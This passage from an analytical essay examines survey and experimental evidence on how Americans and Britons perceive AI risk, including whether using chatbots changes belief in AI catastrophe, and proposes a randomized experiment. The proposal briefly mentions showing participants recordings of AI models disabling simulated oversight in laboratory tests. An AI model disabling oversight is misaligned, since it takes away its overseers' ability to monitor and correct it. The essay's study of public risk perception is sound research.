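People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others too. The average correlation between pairs of the 16 problems was 0.48, and a factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation. These two findings are nearly equivalent, because if every pair had a correlation of 0.48, the main factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

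Travis M. interprets this factor as a person's overall level of concern about AI. That may be right, but it could also arise if some people gave high ratings throughout because they were in an anxious mood, disliked technology companies, or read "extremely" as a milder word than others do. All 16 questions asked about concern on the same scale and none asked about reassurance, so the survey can't separate these possibilities. Molan and colleagues also found a general sense of danger across their 12 questions about robots, alongside the four more specific components.

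A person's answer about superintelligence may reflect general unease more than a view on the subject. Such unease could explain why answers on extinction have moved along with answers about AI in daily life. It can't explain the order of the 16 worries, though, because the same people rated all of them. Unease might lead an anxious person to rate every worry a 4 and a calm person to rate every worry a 1, but it wouldn't lead either of them to rate misinformation above AI suffering.

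### Like, dislike and the direction of cause

A more troublesome kind of mood is a feeling about one particular technology. Risk researchers have repeatedly found that people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as less useful, and Brauner and colleagues found the same for AI. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between ratings of risk and benefit was −0.52. In reality, risk and benefit often go together. For example, a drug strong enough to cure a disease is often strong enough to harm the patient. People may like or dislike a development and then answer every question about it accordingly.

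The German data are consistent with this. Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for more than 96% of the differences in how positively people judged the statements. A share that large would be unsurprising if "risky", "useless" and "negative" were three ways of expressing the same dislike, but remarkable if people were weighing risks against benefits.

The nine qualities may have the same problem. Suppose a woman has disliked nuclear power ever since she saw a documentary about Chernobyl. When asked to rate it, she calls it uncontrollable, deadly and badly understood, and also very risky. The ratings would correlate as the paradigm predicts, even though her view of the qualities didn't produce her view of the risk. Factor analysis can't show whether people's views of the qualities cause their views of the risk.

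An experiment could test whether people see AI as risky because it seems uncontrollable or because they dislike it. Researchers might change only how controllable AI seems, by telling a random half of participants about a reliable way to shut down a misbehaving AI system, and then ask everyone how controllable and how risky AI is. If the informed half rated AI as more controllable and less risky, the sense that AI is uncontrollable would explain some of the perceived risk. If they believed the information but rated AI just as risky as the other half did, dislike would be a better explanation.

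### What the averages conceal

Each point on Slovic's chart is a group average. If half the public rated AI 7 for dread and the other half rated it 1, the chart would show it at 4, a rating nobody gave.

Groups differ in how risky they think AI is. In an early study, Castelo and Ward asked 400 American online workers how risky it was to rely on AI. On a 100-point scale, women rated AI for medical diagnosis about 11 points riskier than men did, and driverless cars about 10 points riskier. Socially conservative people saw more risk in both uses than liberals did. Castelo and Ward attributed this to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threat and uncertainty, and expected the difference to be largest where AI mistakes would matter most.

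If that sensitivity were the main influence, conservatives should have remained the more worried group. But Clearer Thinking found no link between politics and overall concern in October 2025, and by September 2026 liberals were much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. The surveys asked different questions, and a person can distrust driverless cars without fearing extinction, but a fixed trait is still a poor explanation for a gap that disappeared and then reversed.

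Averaging also affects which dimensions appear. Slovic's method averages ratings over people and then compares hazards, so it can find that new hazards tend to be poorly understood. Clearer Thinking compared people, and found that those who fear one thing tend to fear another. A correlation across hazards doesn't imply one across people, or vice versa. Newness and dread may be unrelated across hazards, as they roughly are in the invented example, while the people who find AI newest may dread it most.

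*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tests the paradigm by comparing people, using three sets of data on how Americans saw COVID-19, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread always grouped together, and so did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. The grouping of the other qualities varied. For two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension.

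Whether control separates from dread matters more for AI than for most hazards, because control is central to the debate about AI. If the two sometimes separate, a high dread score may not mean that people think AI is beyond control, and people who expect to lose control of AI may not find the prospect especially deadly. The German ratings hint at such a split. Respondents rated loss of control as more likely and riskier than the destruction of humanity, although many researchers see the first as a possible route to the second. Anybody placing AI on the chart should therefore report its ratings for control and fatal consequences separately before combining them.

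### Dread, dismissal and low priority

Dread should work against the absurdity heuristic, because people who dread a hazard are unlikely to dismiss it. They pay attention to it, want its risk reduced and are ready to see a small accident as a bad sign.

But Fischhoff and Slovic asked about hazards that everyone knew existed, such as nuclear reactors. AI is now such a hazard, whereas an AI takeover has not happened and may never happen. Dread may therefore explain attitudes to the technology better than it explains beliefs about the catastrophe. That would fit the German survey, in which respondents gave very high risk ratings to supervision by AI and loss of control but a middling one to the end of humanity. It would also fit the finding that large majorities of Americans want the government to keep AI under human control.

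AI's low priority among voters does not directly contradict the paradigm, because Slovic's respondents rated hazards one at a time and said how strictly to regulate each. Someone can want very tight rules for nuclear waste and never think of it when voting. Similarly, people can dread AI and still rank it below the cost of living.

The low priority people give AI risk suggests that a dread rating on a questionnaire reflects less fear than the word implies. Kieslich and colleagues distinguish perceiving a threat from feeling fear, and borrow an example from the sociologist Andrew Tudor. A tiger is the same animal in a zoo as in the jungle, but a visitor fears it much less in a cage, while still agreeing that tigers are deadly and hard to control. Many people may rate AI in the same way, as something that would be terrible if it got out, while assuming that it is contained for now.

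Another possibility is that strong fear makes people look away. In the Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory of health warnings, people who see a serious threat and no way of coping with it become afraid and avoid the subject. Kieslich and colleagues note that tests of the model have not clearly confirmed it. The model is also a risky defense of the paradigm, because if dread can lead people either to demand action or to avoid the subject, no ranking of AI could count as evidence against dread's influence.

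A survey could test the avoidance explanation. If it is right, people who dread AI and feel helpless about it should follow AI news less closely than people who dread it and think they can do something. If both groups follow the news equally closely and still rank AI low, avoidance is probably not the reason, and their dread is more like an opinion that AI is dangerous than a feeling of being threatened by it.

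## Does using chatbots make catastrophe easier to believe?

Millions of people now use AI chatbots regularly, and theories of why people neglect risks give reasons to expect that this will make AI catastrophe easier to believe, as well as reasons to expect the opposite. Familiarity may make AI seem less dangerous, but it may also give people a better idea of how capable it is.

### What a chatbot could teach its user

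Suppose a bookkeeper who thinks of computers as calculators asks a chatbot to reconcile a client's accounts, and it finishes in two minutes what usually takes her an afternoon. She has now seen a machine do skilled work, though she still can't remember an AI catastrophe. If the lack of precedent was keeping her estimate of the risk low, that estimate should rise, because she can more easily imagine what a stronger system might do.

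Now suppose she has used the chatbot every day for a year. It has saved her hundreds of hours and harmed nobody, though it has invented two tax rules. People usually react less and less to something they meet repeatedly without harm, which psychologists call habituation. AI would seem less new and mysterious to her, so it would score lower on the "unknown" dimension. The invented tax rules might also reassure her, since a program that gets tax wrong seems unlikely to overpower humanity. But they could frighten her if she heard that somebody wanted the same program to run a power station.

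Suppose she began the year thinking that AI had a 20% chance of ever becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that if it did, people had a 10% chance of losing control of it with catastrophic results. Her overall estimate was then 2%. If the accounts persuade her to raise the 20% to 60%, her overall estimate should rise to 6%.

The harmless year is much weaker evidence, because an AI whose successors will one day escape control would probably be helpful with invoices now. If such an AI had a 95% chance of getting through the year without harming her, and a safe one was certain to, her 10% should fall only to 9.5% (0.095 ÷ 0.995), making her overall estimate 5.7%. So if using chatbots makes people much less worried, they have either learned that AI is less capable than they thought or been reassured by something that isn't good evidence.

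### The gap in 2023

In April 2023, YouGov found that 37% of Americans who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. The poll had only 1,000 respondents, but if 150 were frequent users and 500 never used AI, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine points.

Frequent users were about as concerned about nuclear weapons as never-users (70% and 69%), so they weren't more worried about everything. But the answers by age follow the same pattern, with younger and older people about equally concerned about nuclear weapons and 30 points apart on AI. If frequent users were mostly young, age would explain some of the difference between them and other people.

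Age probably doesn't fully explain why 63% of frequent users were concerned. If concern depended only on age, the figure for frequent users would be a weighted average of the figures for each age group. Among under-30s, 60% were concerned. Assuming the middle-aged were no more worried than the young, the figure for frequent users would have been at most 60%, even if all of them had been under 30. A more realistic mix of ages would have put it well below that, so something else must have contributed.

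An interest in AI news could explain a link between using chatbots and fearing AI. Somebody who followed technology closely in the spring of 2023 was more likely both to try ChatGPT and to read the open letter calling for a pause. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI varied with their experience of language models, their trust in science and how cautious they thought society should be about innovation. Trust in science and caution about innovation could also influence both who uses AI and who fears it.

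### Does the gap survive in 2026?

Nobody seems to have published the comparison since. In April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 people both how often they used AI and how concerned they were that it would end the human race. Its published tables break the answers down by age, party, income and other characteristics, but not by how often people use AI. YouGov could therefore check whether the 2023 gap still exists with the data it already has.

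The results that pollsters have published by AI use in 2026 mostly cover AI's general effects, and users are less worried about those than non-users. In March, YouGov found that 26% of regular users expected AI to be mostly or entirely negative for society, while 39% expected it to be positive. The negative share was 51% among people who had used AI but didn't use it regularly, and about 60% among those who had never used it. Weekly users also leaned positive the previous summer, when 51% expected a positive impact and 27% a negative one (YouGov, 2025).

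The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about more specific effects in two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, one in February and March and the other in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it up to "a few times", and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day. The table shows the June and July results.

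| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the United States over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Bad for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Bad for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Bad for the accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

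Heavy users were much less gloomy about AI as a whole, but just as gloomy as everyone else about jobs and privacy. So if using AI does reassure people, it does so only on some topics. One guess is that a user can see whether a chatbot helps her daughter with algebra, but can't see what the company does with her data or whether her employer is planning layoffs. She can't see whether people will keep control of future AI systems either. If this guess is right, heavy users' views on catastrophe should follow the pattern for jobs and privacy more than the pattern for education.

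*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found a similar pattern. In its survey of 960 Americans, 93% of whom used generative AI, respondents generally rated the tools' capabilities more highly than their impact.

Neither Annenberg survey asked about catastrophe, so the surveys don't show that the 2023 gap has closed or reversed. A regular user could expect AI to cure diseases and also be somewhat concerned that it will kill everyone. The nearest recent evidence is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, where people who used generative AI more were less inclined to agree that AI systems with feelings or experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them. The question was about an unusual kind of AI, and someone who disagreed might think both kinds were dangerous.

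### People choose whether to use AI

People may avoid AI because they are already pessimistic about it. The Annenberg surveys contain a hint of this. Between the spring and the summer, the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users who expected AI to be bad for the country rose from 46% to 54%. Light users became less pessimistic, while opinion in the country as a whole hardly changed, so critics of AI may have stopped using it and joined the non-users. But the changes within each group are small enough to be due to chance, and some of the fall in use may have come from students being on holiday.

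Politics makes the comparison harder. In YouGov's March poll, very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%). Liberals are now also more worried than conservatives about extinction, by 17 points in September 2026. A survey that ignored politics would therefore make regular use seem to reduce worry more than it does.

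The distortion is probably small. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and each group uses AI at those rates. Liberals would make up 39% of regular users (18 ÷ 46) and 53% of everyone else (82 ÷ 154). If liberals are 17 points more worried than conservatives, regular users would be about 2.4 points less worried than everyone else even if using AI had no effect (0.14 × 17). That could hide a small effect of use, but not one the size of the 2023 gap. Politics can't explain the 2023 gap either, because liberals and conservatives were about equally worried then.

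Many liberals have tried AI but few have kept using it, which also has two possible explanations. They may have disliked the chatbots themselves, or they may have disliked the AI companies and the president's support for them.

### Knowing about AI and using it

People who say they know a lot about AI hold stronger views in both directions. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 Americans how much they knew about AI, how excited and concerned they were about it, and whether it would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

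| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Expect more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 44% | 54% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 37% | 55% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 12% | 61% |

Those who claimed the most knowledge were the most likely to be very concerned, but they were also far more likely to be excited than those who claimed hardly any. They were slightly less likely to expect harm in their own lives. People who have worked in the technology industry also seem more likely to have an opinion. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that about 6% of them were unsure whether they were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with about 14% of all adults. The other technology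 workers were split fairly evenly. Familiarity seems to help people form an opinion without pushing them strongly to one side.

Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of knowledge. In the summer of 2026, Rutgers University asked 5,154 Americans whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. But daily users judged only 49% of the statements correctly, compared with 48% for all respondents. If each statement was simply true or false, guessing would have produced about the same score. People who use AI daily apparently learn to work with it and become more confident, but learn little about the technology itself.

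Knowing the arguments about AI risk is different from having experience with AI. In Field's survey of AI experts, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI. Only 15% of those who knew the concept agreed. Everybody in the survey had a background in AI, so many of the people who trusted the off switch must have had a lot of experience with AI systems. That experience doesn't seem to replace thinking about how AI might escape control, though some people may have learned about scalable oversight because they were already worried.

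### Two rising lines

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI while using it more. Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. These figures don't show whether using AI made people more pessimistic.

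But the people who started using AI that year can't explain the whole change. They were about 6% of the public, and pessimism rose by 11 points. Even if every new user had become a pessimist, nearly half of the rise would have to come from other people. People who already used AI began using it for more things, and that may have made some of them more pessimistic.

A fall in the share of undecided people also accounts for much of the rise. The share with no opinion fell seven points, from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell four points, from 38% to 34%. Together, these declines equal the 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm than good. Many of the new pessimists may have formed a first opinion rather than changed an old one.

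Other things changed that year too. The share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and people can hear about layoffs without using a chatbot. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose between the spring and summer of 2026 from 53% to 64% among non-users, and from 48% to 60% among both light and heavy users. Opposition rose by a similar amount in all three groups, so using AI can't have been the main cause.

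According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but 82% of the 34,211 Britons YouGov surveyed in April and May 2023 had never used it. If Americans were similar, most of the people who became worried that year were reacting to what they had heard about AI.

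The flat national figure since 2023 hides opposite movements by age.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Using chatbots doesn't seem to simply raise or lower concern about AI. Young adults are among the most likely to have used AI, and their concern has grown. People aged 50 to 64 have also taken up chatbots since 2023, but their concern has fallen by 12 points. Young adults may be turning against AI for other reasons, because they are looking for their first jobs. According to Pew, the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Gallup (2026) also found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use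 AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. These findings don't cover worry about extinction, which was already highest among under-30s in 2023.

### What happens when researchers hand people a chatbot

Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing for themselves whether to use AI, because researchers assign them to use it or not. The experiment that comes closest to addressing catastrophe took place in July 2023. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age Britons with ChatGPT accounts. Participants had to improve a rude and badly spelled work email, judge two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to, then asked everyone about AI.

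| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Agreed, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| AI or a robot is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% (could be chance) |

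In a study by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT for less than half an hour reduced the share of participants who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity by about ten percentage points, with a margin of error of six points. The researchers had publicly registered a prediction that using AI would make attitudes more negative, so they were not looking for this result. Men and women reacted about equally.

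The experiment is good evidence that a pleasant and useful session makes people more favourable to AI immediately afterwards. It is weaker evidence about belief in catastrophe. "A serious threat to humanity" could mean mass unemployment or widespread misinformation, and participants did not estimate a probability or see any mention of extinction. One session also can't show habituation, which takes repetition. The participants may just have been grateful for help with dull tasks.

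The experiment is also hard to reconcile with YouGov's poll from three months earlier, in which frequent users of AI in America were 26 points more worried than people who never used it. If using AI lowers worry by ten points, the people who became frequent users must have been 36 points more worried to begin with, a larger gap than the 30 points between the youngest and oldest adults. It seems more likely that the effect of one session wears off, or that it doesn't extend to the question YouGov asked.

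*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment from April 2023, in which some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot. Those people enjoyed the chatbot more, feared it less and had a more critical and realistic view of its abilities than the others. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but no less afraid of it in abstract or speculative ones. This suggests that people don't generalise from a harmless chat to AI as a whole. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, since two groups of 110 could easily differ by 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question by chance.

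Two weaker studies also found that using chatbots reassures people. In *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), about 20 students saw AI as less of a threat after guided practice with ChatGPT, but there was no comparison group. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* surveyed the same people before and after ChatGPT's release. Those who tried it were more likely to move from "don't know" to seeing benefits in medical AI, even as the population as a whole became a little more cautious. Following the same people is better than comparing different ones, but they had chosen for themselves whether to try ChatGPT.

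All of these studies began with the chatbots of 2023 or earlier, which made frequent mistakes and could do little without a person typing each instruction. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that Haslberger and colleagues ran their experiment when such tools were new, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI grows more powerful. People might also find catastrophe easier to believe, because watching an AI agent work unsupervised for a day is very different from watching a chatbot correct an email.

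### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given people access to chatbots, or shown them what advanced AI can do, and then measured whether they believed in an AI catastrophe. The studies of arguments measured the most similar outcomes, but Kestin and Soares tested a talk, and Engagious told its focus groups about an incident. Researchers have shown that the necessary methods work on other subjects. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months to see whether chatbot use preceded loneliness or loneliness preceded use. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* linked several waves of a survey to an analysis of the news about ChatGPT to relate what people read to changes in their views.

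A suitable experiment would recruit people who use AI only occasionally, because the fifth of Americans who had not used it in the past month are probably unusual. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would carry on as before, and the second would get three months of free access to a leading AI agent for everyday tasks. The third and fourth would get the same access and also watch recordings. The third would see an agent finish a long and difficult job by itself, and the fourth would see models disable simulated oversight in laboratory tests.

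Participants would estimate the chance of extinction and of permanent disempowerment by 2100, choosing from options that include small probabilities. They would also rate AI's capabilities, how well people can control it, its present harms and its general effect on their lives. They would answer before the experiment, straight after it and six months later. The survey would ask about capability and control separately because three explanations of a change in belief predict different patterns of answers.

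| If use works by | Belief that AI is capable | Belief that people can control it | Belief in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying an example of what AI can do | Rises | Stays the same | Rises |
| Revealing mistakes | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| Habituation | Stays the same or rises | Rises | Falls |

The experiment would need about 1,550 people in each group to detect a change from 45% to 50% four times out of five, if the researchers asked only once. They would need fewer if they also asked the same people beforehand, because they could then allow for existing differences. In the Annenberg surveys, people's expectations of AI's impact in the spring and the summer had a correlation of 0.64. If answers about catastrophe were equally stable, each group would need about 900 people (1,550 × (1 − 0.64²)), or roughly 3,700 in all. The researchers might need more, because some members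 of the comparison group would use free chatbots anyway, which would shrink the measured effect.

The group that watched models disable oversight would be the most informative. If its members came to believe in catastrophe more than the people who only saw an agent do a difficult job, the precedent people lack would be one of AI escaping control, which they would not get from using chatbots for routine tasks such as invoices.
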